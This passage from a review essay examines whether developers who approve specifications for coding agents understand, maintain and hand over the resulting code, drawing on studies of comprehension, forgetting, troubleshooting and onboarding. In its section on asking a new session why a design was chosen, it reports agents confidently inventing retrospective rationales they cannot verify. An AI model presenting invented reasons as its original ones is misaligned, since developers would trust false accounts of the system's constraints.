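Other research on professionals is about how they work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers keep control of agents instead of accepting code on trust. By contrast, most of the spec-first practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed a year later relied mainly on tests that agents had written, and only some also reviewed the code by hand. Neither study tested whether developers could explain the code. The evidence is enough to say that some professionals have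 the students' problem, but far too limited to say how many.

### Separating approval from haste, inexperience and unread code

Students had trouble explaining their programs before agents existed. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites earlier research in which about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain them, even though they had no AI system to write the code for them. The 58% in the Latin American course therefore shouldn't be compared with a baseline of zero.

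Sarne and colleagues also examined 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The students could use AI, and worked from six or seven pages of instructions that specified what to build and included an outline of the program. An AI examiner then asked each student three questions about particular lines of their own code. Exam scores had no detectable relationship with the quality of the code, and nearly everyone did well on the automatic tests. The exam scores did correlate with students' average grades, at 0.42.

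Nobody has checked those scores against human examiners, but the pattern agrees with Balepur and colleagues' experiment, in which weaker programmers produced good websites with an agent but understood them less well. Students' limited skills therefore probably explain much of the ignorance in these courses. An experienced approver should do better, although the developer who scored zero shows that experience isn't enough for someone who never looks at the code.

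Less experienced developers also tend to read less of their AI-generated code, so the effects of inexperience and of not reading are hard to separate. Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 people, mostly software engineers, and 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. About one in ten of those with up to seven years' experience said this, compared with about half of those with eight years or more. If experienced developers understand their agents' code better, that could be because they read more of it, because they get more out of what they read, or both.

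The role of time pressure is clearer because students in three of the courses named it themselves. At Victoria, some students regained their judgement after the deadlines were relaxed, but they also had a lecture and a lab on working with AI, so the extra time may not be the reason they improved.

None of these studies compared people who approved a specification with people who built the same program without one, so it is still unknown whether approval makes developers understand the code more or less. The studies do show that a specification can be clear, and even complete enough to build from, while the person using it still can't explain the program. All 13 Swiss students had clarified their requirements, and the developer who scored zero had the required behaviour in writing throughout.

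The studies also provide little evidence about an approver who has spent hours answering an agent's questions and correcting its draft, because many of the students got their specifications from a short prompt and the golf developers were given theirs. Such an approver might know more from the start. But in Osaka, three teams' understanding fell and then recovered within a few weeks under the same workflow, so the spec-first process alone could not have determined how well they knew their code.

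## Changing and repairing the code later

A developer can deliver a program that passes its tests and matches its specification without knowing how it works. In the golf experiment by Qiao and colleagues, the developer who could explain nothing passed far more tests than one who explained their solution well. A manager who saw only the two programs would probably have asked the wrong person to maintain them. *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025) argues that programming courses should assess correctness and comprehension separately, but customers usually check only correctness at delivery.

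The approver may not notice that they understand the code poorly, either. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who accept an AI's output with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong. Many of the students who worked with agents knew they understood their code poorly, but they had little reason to fix this while the program worked. Poor understanding starts to slow the work when someone asks for a change or the program fails, and by then the approver has forgotten some of what they knew.

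### How fast developers forget code

Developers forget even the code they wrote themselves. In 2018, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues, in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, surveyed 60 open-source developers, who each picked a file they had worked on and rated from memory how well they knew it. A rating of 1 meant barely knowing what the file was for, and 9 meant knowing its purpose, its structure and how the project used it. The researchers compared the ratings with the dates of each developer's edits, using a forgetting curve that goes back to the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

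*R* = e^(−*t*/*s*)

Here *R* is the share of the knowledge that remains after *t* days, and *s* is the strength of the memory. For the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day, the median *s* was 65. At that rate, a developer loses half of their knowledge in about 45 days (65 × ln 2) and three-quarters in 90. When the researchers asked directly how long it takes to forget half of a file, the developers' answers averaged 40 days.

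These figures are rough. The developers rated their own memories, and the researchers calculated the strength from the same ratings they compared with the curve. The lowest possible rating also counted as 10%, so the survey could not have recorded the 6% that the formula gives after six months.

The more days developers had spent editing a file, the better they said they knew it (a correlation of 0.67). One who had edited a file on 11 days still rated their knowledge of it 8 after 299 days. Developers also knew a file better if they had written more of its current lines (0.55). But how closely they followed other people's changes to the file was almost unrelated to how well they knew it (0.04). This surprised the researchers, who suspect that some developers had only read the notifications.

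In spec-first work, the agent makes most of the edits. An approver who requests ten changes thinks ten times about what the program should do, but may see the code only through the agent's summaries. That is more like following a colleague's changes than making them. If the pattern in the survey also holds for agents' code, approving ten changes will help the approver remember the code much less than making them would.

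People who use AI also remember less to begin with. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of New South Wales in which 55 computer science students had up to 30 minutes to complete three unfinished C functions, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The students then answered ten open questions about general programming ideas and the details of their solutions, without seeing their code. They answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

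| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Score for recall, straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Score for recall, 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |
| Could not recall any line of their code, straight afterwards | 24% | 4% |
| Could not recall any line of their code, 48 hours later | 41% | 4% |

The ChatGPT group started lower but did not forget significantly faster, although the bottom two rows seem to show faster forgetting. The share of students who could recall a line accurately fell from 85% to 65% in the web search group and from 48% to 45% in the ChatGPT group. Bergh and Vassar did no statistical tests on single questions. The ChatGPT group had also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes compared with 24, which may partly explain why they remembered less.

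Two days is too short to show how the groups would compare after several months. Neither group's average fell by more than two points, and answering the questions once may have helped students remember the answers. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that people forget AI-written code unusually fast; approvers have trouble because they know less about the code to begin with.

Forgetting also narrows the gap in knowledge between the person who wrote the code and the person who approved its specification. According to the survey's curve, a developer who wrote the clinic's hourly sweep by hand in January and never went back to it would know very little about it by July. They might relearn it faster than someone who had never read it, but neither study tested how quickly people relearn code. A fair comparison after six months should therefore assume that both people need to read the program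 and that only the author has read it before.

### What a safe change requires

Suppose patients complain about early texts, and the clinic asks for none before 8:00 a.m. The obvious edit is a line that skips any sweep before 8:00. But the 7:00 sweep covers the next day's appointments between 7:00 and 8:00, and the 8:00 sweep covers only those between 8:00 and 9:00, so a patient due at 7:30 will never get a reminder. A test of the new rule will pass because the program sends nothing before 8:00, and so will an older test that uses an afternoon appointment.

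To make this edit safely, the developer has to predict how it will affect behaviour that nobody asked to change. They need to know that the search window is one hour long because the sweep runs every hour. If no one recorded that reason, the code may show only two numbers, perhaps in a different file from the schedule. They often also need to know what the old version left in the database, such as card payments already waiting when the shop changes its delays. The specification helps by requiring a reminder for every patient, but it can't show which line that requirement depends on.

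Programmers have two main ways of finding such connections. Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues (1987), in *Mental models and software maintenance*, videotaped experienced programmers extending a personnel database. Some worked systematically, tracing how data moved through the whole program before they changed anything. Others read code only as they needed it, and tried to read only the part they had to change. The systematic readers made changes that worked, but the as-needed readers did not, because they had not learned how the program's parts affected one another.

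That program was only about 200 lines long, which weakens the argument for reading everything. In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson (1991) gave 12 programmers a 636-line text formatter, and none of them read it systematically. On average, they looked at a fifth of its procedures and functions and never saw any mention of another quarter. They generally did well, but missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. The researchers thought most of these would have become obvious if participants had been able to run their changes. An approver can run the clinic's program, but would see the missing reminder only if they tried an appointment before 8:00.

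In *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas gave 38 students six hours to make two changes to a larger program, a library system of 3,600 lines. The students who read the code systematically were more likely to get the changes right, although the researchers had expected that strategy to work badly on a program of that size. The students chose their own strategy, so the better programmers may have been more inclined to read the whole system.

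Even 3,600 lines is short for code written by an agent. The Latin American students' projects were typically about three times as long after one week, and few people will read that much before changing one rule about texts. Most approvers will have to read only what they need, so they must have some idea of which parts might be relevant. The programmers in the 1991 experiment often worked this out from names. One who had heard of a procedure that printed footers correctly guessed the name of the matching one for headers. They turned to the written descriptions of the code mainly when they got stuck. An approver could use a specification in the same way, but they would find only the relevant requirement there and would still have to find the code for it.

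The developer could ask an agent to make the change, and the agent might read the whole program and notice the patient at 7:30. Whether that justifies leaving maintenance to agents is disputed, and agents can also make later changes harder by duplicating code. Ma and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to rewrite an existing function's logic when they didn't build on that function. Giving an agent the full source code of its earlier work didn't increase its reuse of that work, which stayed at about 29%, no better than when the researchers gave it nothing. A short description of the existing functions worked better, but it also encouraged agents to reuse them, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the description from that of the encouragement.

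There is little direct evidence on how relying on AI affects a person's later changes to the code. The students who extended zic-zac-zoe did about equally well whether or not an agent had written their first version, but they began extending it in the same session. In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the 21-person experiment mentioned earlier, the people who struggled without AI were those who had let it steer them. This suggests that how people use AI affects how much they can carry over to a new task. But the sample was small, and many approvers will still have the agent for the next request.

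### How developers diagnose a failure

When a program fails, developers have to find out for themselves what to work on, whereas a change request tells them. For *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), Starr and Storey interviewed 27 professional developers about what they do in this situation and how it feels. The paper defines troubleshooting as the mental work of building a model of what caused unexpected behaviour. Troubleshooting begins with a "puzzling event", when the program does something the developer can't explain with their mental model. The developer experiments, guided by intuition from past problems, until the behaviour makes sense. Then they try a fix, and if it doesn't work they go back to troubleshooting.

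Take the clinic patient who booked at the last minute, got a text at once and then moved the appointment to the following week. The patient misses the new appointment and tells the receptionist that no reminder came. A developer who approved the specification but hasn't read the code might proceed like this:

1. They know the patient should have received a text, so they know something is wrong. They don't know whether the sweep stopped, the phone company rejected the message or the patient overlooked it.
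2. They check the program's log, which shows that the sweep ran at the right time and texted other patients. This rules out a stopped sweep.
3. They compare the patient's record with the record of someone who did get a text. The patient who got no reminder already had a "done" mark before the sweep ran. This is how the developer learns that the program uses such marks.
4. They suspect that the immediate text set the mark and that moving the appointment didn't clear it. To check, they book a made-up patient for the next morning, move the appointment to the following week and see whether the sweep skips it.
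5. They make the program clear the mark whenever an appointment moves. Soon afterwards, a patient whose appointment moved by ten minutes gets two reminders, and the developer has to think again.

A developer who already knew about the mark could have gone straight to the patient's record. Starr and Storey's interviewees described the same difference. A familiar kind of error may still take work to fix, but it isn't very confusing, because the developer knows where to look. Knowing the specification helps the approver notice the fault and decide what the right behaviour would be, but it helps much less with finding the cause.

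Starr and Storey review earlier research with similar findings. In one experiment, 12 professional engineers spent a combined month working on 27 real bugs. They essentially agreed on the explanation for each bug, but found four of the bugs very difficult to diagnose because certain settings, functions or data structures were undocumented. In two laboratory studies of GitHub Copilot, with 24 and 20 participants, developers found it easier to get started with AI but harder to troubleshoot the code it produced. Copilot has changed a great deal since then, so these two studies are better evidence that the effects exist than of how large they are today.

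Developers who write their own code get a lot of practice with puzzling events while building it. One interviewee said that "this happens hundreds of times a day", mostly for just a moment. In spec-first work, the agent handles most of them, so the approver may not face one until the program is in use, when such events are harder to investigate. Another interviewee explained that a failure in a live system can involve many servers and other people's code, so developers have to work from logs and graphs as well as the program itself.

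Confusion is also tiring, and several interviewees said they needed breaks. Some said that a tired developer skims code and sees what they expect it to do. One developer had struggled with a problem on a Friday evening and thought of a possible cause the next morning. The program could check its data at two levels, and the developer had been looking at the results of only one. The developer could think of this after a rest because they already knew the other level existed. Someone who had approved the specification but never come across that level could not have remembered it, however rested they were.

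Starr and Storey based their theory on interviews about what developers remembered, and many of the developers came from Starr's own network. The interviews describe how people diagnose failures but don't measure how much longer diagnosis takes for someone who has never read the code. The closest evidence is the mutation experiment, where people were much slower to find errors in unseen code than in their own. The gap could be wider in a large live system, because there is far more code to search, or narrower, because even the author won't remember most of the code.

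The approver can also hand the failure to an agent, and today's agents will often find the cause. That leaves the approver with only the failures the agent can't resolve, which are probably the hardest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and other automated systems in her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators to monitor the system and take over when it goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so operators who have mostly watched are out of practice when the plant behaves abnormally and they have to act as experts. They also need time to work out what the plant has been doing.

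Bainbridge noted that the operators of early automated plants had often run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Many of today's approvers learned to debug before agents existed. They may keep that general skill for years and still lack experience with a particular program's code, because they never worked on it by hand. Newer developers could lack both the general skill and that experience. The AI group's weakness on debugging questions in the Trio experiment fits Bainbridge's argument, but one session with an assistant can't show how a person's skill changes over years.

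### Evidence from teams and companies

Storey's student team, which could hardly make progress by week eight, shows what these difficulties might look like in a project. Storey thinks the students were right to concentrate on getting quick feedback on their ideas, and they accepted a loss of shared understanding along with some messy code. But this is an anecdote about one team, with no similar team working without AI for comparison. The diagnosis comes from the team's instructor's conversations with the students. Storey allows that the code may also have been messy, so poor structure could have caused some of the breakages.

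According to Storey, signs of cognitive debt include surprising results, reluctance to change the program, and worry about losing the only person who understands it. These are sensible signs for a team to watch for, but Storey's paper doesn't test how well they predict later trouble. A badly structured program can also produce surprising results, even when its developers know it well.

Company surveys report similar problems on a larger scale, though firms that sell a solution paid for most of them. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes, which found that coding agents had sped up the writing of code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. Undo, which paid for the survey, sells debugging software, according to its chief technology officer's article *Undo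 CTO*. The finding is believable, because faster writing would make debugging a larger share of the work even if debugging took as long as before. For the same reason, the finding doesn't establish that developers understand their programs less well.

New Relic, which sells software for monitoring live systems, published more specific figures. According to IT Brief UK, 82% of New Relic's respondents had experienced at least one failure linked to AI-generated code in the previous six months. Nearly 62% of technology leaders said their teams often trusted such code enough to release it without checking every line. But companies had failures in live systems before they had AI, and there is no matching figure for code that people wrote. The 82% would also rise as AI wrote a larger share of the code, even if that code were no less reliable. And it counts a failure that took five minutes to repair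 the same as one that took a week, although an approver's lack of understanding should show in the repair time.

None of these studies or surveys followed an agent-built program through the months after its release. That would require comparing programs that agents built from approved specifications with similar programs that developers wrote themselves, and timing each later change and repair. Failure counts alone could be misleading, because a team that is afraid to change its program may have very few failures. At the clinic, such a team would tell patients to silence their phones at night instead of fixing the early texts.

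## Joining a codebase that someone else specified

Eventually, someone who took no part in the interview or the approval will have to change the program. Suppose the clinic's developer approved the reminder specification in January, and the clinic hires a second developer in June. How much the new developer can learn from a colleague depends on whether that colleague wrote the program or only approved its specification.

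| Kind of knowledge | Author who wrote the code | Approver | Newcomer with only the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program should do | Knows most of it | Knows it well from answering the agent's questions | Can read the specification, if it is still accurate |
| How it does it | Worked it out while writing | May know only what the agent's summaries mentioned | Can read the code |
| Why its makers built it that way | Remembers some of the rejected options | Knows the reasons for the requirements, but few of the reasons for the design | Knows only the reasons someone wrote down |
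| Where things are | Put them there | Can guess, if the agent followed familiar conventions | Has to search or ask an agent |

A newcomer might ask why each patient gets only one text and why the program uses an hourly sweep. The person who approved the specification can answer the first question but may know no more than the newcomer about the second, and possibly nobody knows. Some of the practitioners whose writing Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed say that onboarding has slowed down for this reason. One notes that teams normally trust an author to understand their own code, and adds, "With AI, that assumption is no longer safe." These are impressions from blog posts and company articles, and the review contains no measurements of how long onboarding takes.

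### Naur's compiler

The newcomers in Naur's compiler case had far more help than most. Group A had written a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run) for a programming language, and it worked very well. Group B had to write one for a slightly extended version of the language on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under their contract, group A supplied the annotated code, full documentation, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

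Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, group A found that group B had not used facilities already built into the compiler, even though the documentation covered them at length. Group B had instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. With that advice, group B got the compiler it wanted.

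Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

A specification would have given group B less information than these documents did, since group B's patches could have met it as well as group A's solutions. The case is good evidence that a specification alone is a poor way to hand over a design, but weaker evidence for Naur's larger claim that no document could have done so. Naur doesn't say how carefully group B had read the documentation, and there was no comparison team with better documents or none. Group A was also judging changes to its own design. The missing guidance may not have been the only cause of the later decline, since Naur expects similar problems in a program whose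 original team changes gradually.

In *Holding A Theory*, a blog reply to Naur, codepoetics argues that the code itself passes on part of the theory, through traces that refer to one another. Codepoetics considers language models extremely good at following these traces, but says they tend to extend programs in odd ways because they have no theory of their own. A modern agent in group B's place might well have found the facilities that group B overlooked. It is less certain that the agent would have used them, because the agents Ma and colleagues tested opened almost all of their earlier code and still duplicated parts of it.

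In spec-first work, the bigger problem is that nobody may have the knowledge of the code that Naur's group A had. The clinic's approver can tell a newcomer that a proposed change would annoy surgical patients, but can't spot that it ignores a facility in code the approver has never read. Naur thought that a completely dead program would hardly ever need reviving, since a company would surely give the new programmers some of the original team's knowledge. With an agent-built program, the approver may still be available but have no knowledge of the implementation to pass on. The newcomer then has to build a theory from the text, which Naur calls difficult, frustrating and slow. He also warns that the new theory may differ from the original and conflict with parts of the code.

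### Experiments with unfamiliar code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested whether code is harder for the next developer to extend if its author had AI help. Their 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, developers added a feature to it, producing 39 solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. Forty of them extended code written with AI help, and 35 extended code written without it.

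| Result of the second phase | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending code written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average code quality, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines the tests ran | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Individual times varied so much that the true difference behind the 37-minute gap could plausibly be anywhere from 90 minutes in favour of AI-assisted code to 38 minutes against it. A second analysis suggested that code from habitual AI users kept a slight quality advantage of about 0.1 points. The quality score is a product of CodeScene, the company where Borg works.

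The experiment could easily have missed a medium-sized effect. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting one, but they had 75, which gave them about a 57% chance. Nearly half of all participants also took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates of how long they had worked.

Everyone in the second phase was a newcomer who had only the repository and could not question the code's author. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of code, but not how well a colleague could explain them. If the main drawback of spec-first work is that the approver can't explain the implementation, this experiment could not have detected it.

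The data also come from late 2024 and the first weeks of 2025, before today's agents. Participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The result is reassuring about code that people and assistants wrote together, but it may not apply to a program that an agent wrote alone. The amount of code added may also matter. One developer with AI help added 10,788 lines, while the most anyone added without it was 660. Borg and colleagues suspect that large additions made some of the next developers feel less productive, but they found no clear pattern.

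A newcomer who uses AI may also get the work done without learning the codebase. Three of the researchers behind the golf experiment and another colleague had studied this earlier. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students 3,818 lines of an unfamiliar sports application and asked them to add two features, with up to 30 minutes for each. The students worked on the first without AI and the second with Copilot. After each feature they answered eight questions about the code, such as which function to inspect if a form failed to reset, or what would happen if a certain block were removed.

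With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on comprehension with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student, who passed 11 tests after pasting the requirements into Copilot, said, "I don't gain the understanding." Everyone used Copilot second, after spending half an hour in the same codebase, so familiarity alone should have raised their comprehension scores. The result is therefore a little worse for Copilot than it looks, unless the students were tired by then.

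Copilot may have helped students find what to change more than it helped them understand the code. Students whose test results improved most tended to gain on questions about what to change and where, and to lose on questions about the effect of a change. Neither relationship remained statistically significant after Qiao and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. However, their study built on an earlier experiment, *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), in which some of the ten students described something similar. One found it easier to see where to edit, while another thought they might be better off without Copilot because they would think more about "what needs to go where".

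Students who understood the code better also checked it more. In the Copilot session, the eight with the higher comprehension scores switched from writing code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. The higher scorers also spent less of the session reading Copilot's responses, 8% compared with 24%. The researchers didn't ask anyone to change how they worked, so stronger programmers may just check more, but frequent checking could still be a good habit for a newcomer to adopt.

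### What disappears when a session ends

A newcomer may be unable to ask the agent why it chose an hourly sweep for the clinic, because a new session starts without the old one's contents unless somebody saved them. A practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues compares this to a senior engineer leaving the company. The knowledge in an agent's session leaves "no forwarding address", whereas the engineer's understanding survives in their memory, notes and chat messages.

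A team can save nearly the whole record of how an agent wrote its code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a log that contains the developer's prompts, the agent's reasoning and replies, and every tool the agent used, with the results. Without such a log, a newcomer has only the code, the specification and any commit messages.

Even a full log may contain fewer reasons than a newcomer would like. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analyses a public collection of 5,851 sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. The agents used tools about 356,000 times, for example to open or edit a file, but replied to the developer or reasoned in writing in only about 54,000 entries. Most tool uses probably need no explanation, but a newcomer who searches the log for one design decision may find the edit and no discussion of it.

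Some reasons are lost while the session is still running. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during long sessions the software replaces earlier material with a shorter version, a step called compaction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) tests an agent that had decided how to change the way a program copies text to the clipboard. The session was resumed many times with different methods of compaction, to measure how often the agent still had its plan when it reached the relevant code. The agent still had the plan in 48% to 70% of runs when the shortened version kept the agent's own sentences, depending on what else the method left out, compared with 33% for a digest and 23% for an ordinary summary.

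After the digest, the agent could see that it had read a particular file but not what it had concluded from it. This was one decision in one session, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the newcomer at the clinic has the same problem with the whole program, because the repository contains the sweep but not the reasoning behind it.

### Asking an agent for reasons it no longer has

The newcomer can still ask a new session about the sweep and will probably get a sensible answer. The agent might read the code and explain that a sweep handles rescheduled appointments better than individual timers do. That is a good argument for a sweep, but the agent inferred it from the code and can't confirm that it was the original reason.

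Suppose the first agent actually chose the sweep because the clinic's hosting company runs scheduled jobs at most once an hour, but never wrote this down. A newcomer who accepts the other explanation will see no harm in running the sweep every ten minutes, so they will change the schedule and shorten the search window to match. The sweep will still run only once an hour and will miss most of the appointments.

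*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replaying a decision (evaluating it again with the same recorded inputs) from asking a model "to invent a retrospective rationale". Replaying the choice of a sweep would require a record of the alternatives, constraints and evidence the agent had at the time, not just a note of the choice. One practitioner whom Tavantzis and colleagues quote worries most about the tone of invented reasons, because an agent that sounds confident is worse than one that admits it doesn't know.

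A reconstructed reason can still be useful. It may correctly describe what the sweep is good for, even if nobody chose it for that reason, and the newcomer can test it. It is least reliable for constraints from outside the code, such as the hosting company's limit. Human authors also forget their reasons, and after six months they might come up with a plausible one instead. But an author who spent a morning arguing with the hosting company is likely to remember the limit.

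If the team saved its sessions, an agent can look for the original reasons instead of guessing. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system that searches old sessions for discussions of a choice, partly by looking for words such as "because" and "rejected". It then builds a history of the decision, from the original design to the final rationale. Every claim in that history points to the message and the saved change it came from, so the newcomer can check it. The system discards sessions that match a question poorly, because including them made its picture of the project worse.

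Industry participants at two expert roundtables, held in Singapore and New York, said they were putting more weight on maintaining specifications, prompts and records of agents' actions together with the code. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026), which summarises the roundtables, doesn't report how many companies do this or whether it has helped anyone who joined a project later.

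### When a newcomer may be better off

Many developers have had to take over an old system with no useful documents after the people who wrote it had left. A newcomer with an up-to-date specification and a coding agent is in a stronger position. The agent can trace where and how the code meets each requirement. The newcomer can also ask the agent as many basic questions as they like, whereas the developers LaToza and colleagues surveyed had to interrupt a teammate.

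Asking an agent how a program works is also safer than asking it why someone built it that way. If the newcomer asks what happens to the "done" mark when a patient moves an appointment, the answer is in the code, and they can test it.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps people learn unfamiliar code. In the first phase of the recipe experiment, eight developers commented on how useful their assistants had been for learning the technology or the project. Two of them used AI only for this kind of learning and wrote all the new code themselves.

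*ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (Anderson, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a newcomer's first task. The researchers asked ten advanced students, all with some industry experience, to fix new-user registration in a 35,000-line program, which involved five of its 227 files. Three of the five students with ChatGPT finished within the three-hour session, as did one of the five without it.

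The students also had written instructions with acceptance criteria and links to the relevant files, much as a newcomer to a spec-first project might. Even so, four of the five who worked without AI didn't complete the task. Nine of the ten students got stuck at some point, including most of those using ChatGPT. Anderson and colleagues found that the assistant sometimes helped students get unstuck and sometimes made things worse. With so few participants, the difference in completion could be due to chance. The sessions used GPT-4o in early 2025, and a current agent might do much more of the work. That might not improve understanding, since the students in the Copilot experiment also got more done without understanding more.

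*LACY* (2026), which presents a tool for guiding newcomers through a codebase, cites research suggesting that assistants are more useful to developers who already know a codebase than to those who still have to learn it. Most assistants respond only when asked, and a newcomer who has never heard of the "done" mark won't think to ask about it. An experienced colleague who knows about the mark might mention it unprompted, but the clinic's approver may not know it exists.

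The newcomer's advantage over someone with an undocumented system also depends on the specification staying accurate, and many specifications fall behind the code. No published study appears to have compared people who join a spec-first project with people who join one that developers wrote by hand. Such a comparison would have to account for who is still available to answer questions. While the approver still works at the clinic, a newcomer can ask why patients who book late get a text immediately. If the approver leaves without recording the reason, the newcomer may not be able to find out the reasons for the requirements either.

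## Whether knowing the specification is enough

A program is harder to change, repair or hand to a newcomer when nobody knows its code. But if agents could do most of that work, people might need to know only the specification. Programmers disagree about this, although both sides accept that nobody can understand every layer of the software they use.

### The case for forgetting the code

Vivek Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, objects to the word "debt". People in finance call it leverage, because borrowing lets them do more than they could with their own money, at the risk of larger losses. Haldar, who has worked at start-ups, thinks a start-up that is still looking for customers should accept messy code in return for speed. The same may be true of code its developers don't understand. Suppose the clinic's developer would need two days to learn how the reminders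 work, and works on online booking for those two days instead. If an agent can make every later change to the reminders, the developer has gained two days.

Haldar's other argument is about abstraction, which means using something through a simple outer description without knowing how it works inside. Someone who writes an app in Python doesn't think about the compiler, the operating system and the processor. Haldar calls abstraction "a license to forget" and argues that it makes Naur's kind of theory possible, because a theory has to fit in a human brain. Haldar thinks the amount and level of detail developers need depend on the decision they are making.

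Haldar thinks that for some kinds of app, developers can already keep the specification and treat the code as disposable, but doesn't say which kinds. Haldar concedes that in most cases agents still make too many mistakes for this. Haldar considers this middle stage the worst because developers have to monitor a system that is almost good enough, the role Bainbridge warned about. The essay is therefore more an argument about where programming is going than a justification for ignoring code today.

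### Comparing an agent with a compiler

Almost nobody reads the machine code that a compiler produces from their source code. An earlier post by Haldar, *LLMs are compilers*, describes prompts as the next level above source code, with today's programming languages as the output. Developers can ignore machine code because their source code has a defined meaning, the same source gives the same result, error messages refer to what they wrote, and their changes survive the next compilation. Whether they can similarly ignore code that an agent writes from a specification depends on how far these conditions still hold.

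The rules of a programming language determine what a program does, so a developer can work out its behaviour without reading the machine code. English has no such rules, so an instruction like "Text patients the day before" could mean 24 hours ahead or any time on the previous day. In a blog post, Keles considers this the main difference between agents and earlier abstractions, more important than unpredictability or made-up answers.

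Even an exact request can leave a decision open. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes asking three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds one to a whole number. In C, adding one to the largest number the type can hold has no defined result, while Python produces a larger number. None of the models caught the difference. The models are now a year old, and the translation arguably breaks no rule, since C allows any result in that case. But this request contained the whole program and still left a decision open, so a page of English will leave many more.

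A team could write the difficult parts in a more formal language. *Position*, a paper on the limits of natural language in software design, proves that beyond a certain level of detail, requirements take more effort to express in prose than in a formal language. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) proposes designing a small language for one subject and having a model translate people's requests into it. The shop could have a notation for specifying retry delays and when changes to them take effect. An approver who read it would know how waiting payments behave, but somebody would have to design the notation, and it would cover only retries.

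Agents often produce different programs from the same specification, as Böckeler found. Haldar replies in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that computers already contain unpredictable parts, such as caches and tasks that run in a varying order, and that engineers use checks to make the whole reliable. This is a good answer, and a team can also avoid the problem by keeping the code it has. But consistency wouldn't give approvers the information they want. If an agent built Design A every time, the shop would still be surprised when waiting payments ignored the new delays.

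Monperrus uses the variation to test the specification. Two engineers or two models build from the same document, and any difference in visible behaviour reveals an ambiguity. The test works well for differences that somebody thinks to look for, which may not include the one between Design A and Design B.

Errors are a harder problem. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* explains that compilers are rarely wrong, so a C or Python developer who gets a surprising result has probably misunderstood the language and can find the cause in the source code. But when the clinic's program crashes, the error message may name a function that the approver has never seen. An agent can translate the message into the terms of the specification, but each translation is a new interpretation, and the approver can't check it against the specification alone because the specification doesn't contain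 the function.

Developers fix a compiled program by changing its source, because the next compilation would overwrite any repair to the machine code. In spec-first projects, people and agents often repair the code directly and leave the specification unchanged. If the clinic rebuilt its program from January's document, it could lose the later repair that clears the "done" mark when an appointment moves. A rebuilt program may also expect stored data in a different format. For example, a payment waiting under Design A has three saved retry times, but a program that used Design B would expect one. To rebuild safely, a team would have to record every repair and the format of its data in the specification or in tests.

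### An earlier attempt with diagrams

In model-driven development, an earlier attempt to work at a higher level than code, developers drew a program as diagrams and had a tool generate the code. The unreadable diagrams that Tornhill remembers came from this method, after vendors added an "action language" to UML, a standard notation for software diagrams.

Changing the software became difficult as well. Build systems, command-line tools and programs that check code for mistakes didn't work inside the vendors' design tools. Tornhill compares this to writing code in Microsoft Word. Agents avoid this problem because they produce ordinary code, which works with those tools. Agents can also draft a specification in minutes, so Agarwal and colleagues think the effort that kept most projects from writing specifications first may no longer be an obstacle. They consider it unknown whether specifications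 for agents will avoid the other problems of earlier methods.

The history of executable diagrams suggests that making specifications more formal may not fix them. The diagrams were much closer to a compiler's source code than English is, which made them useless as an overview. However, Tornhill's account is one person's memory of two companies, and he also blames the rigid planning of the time.

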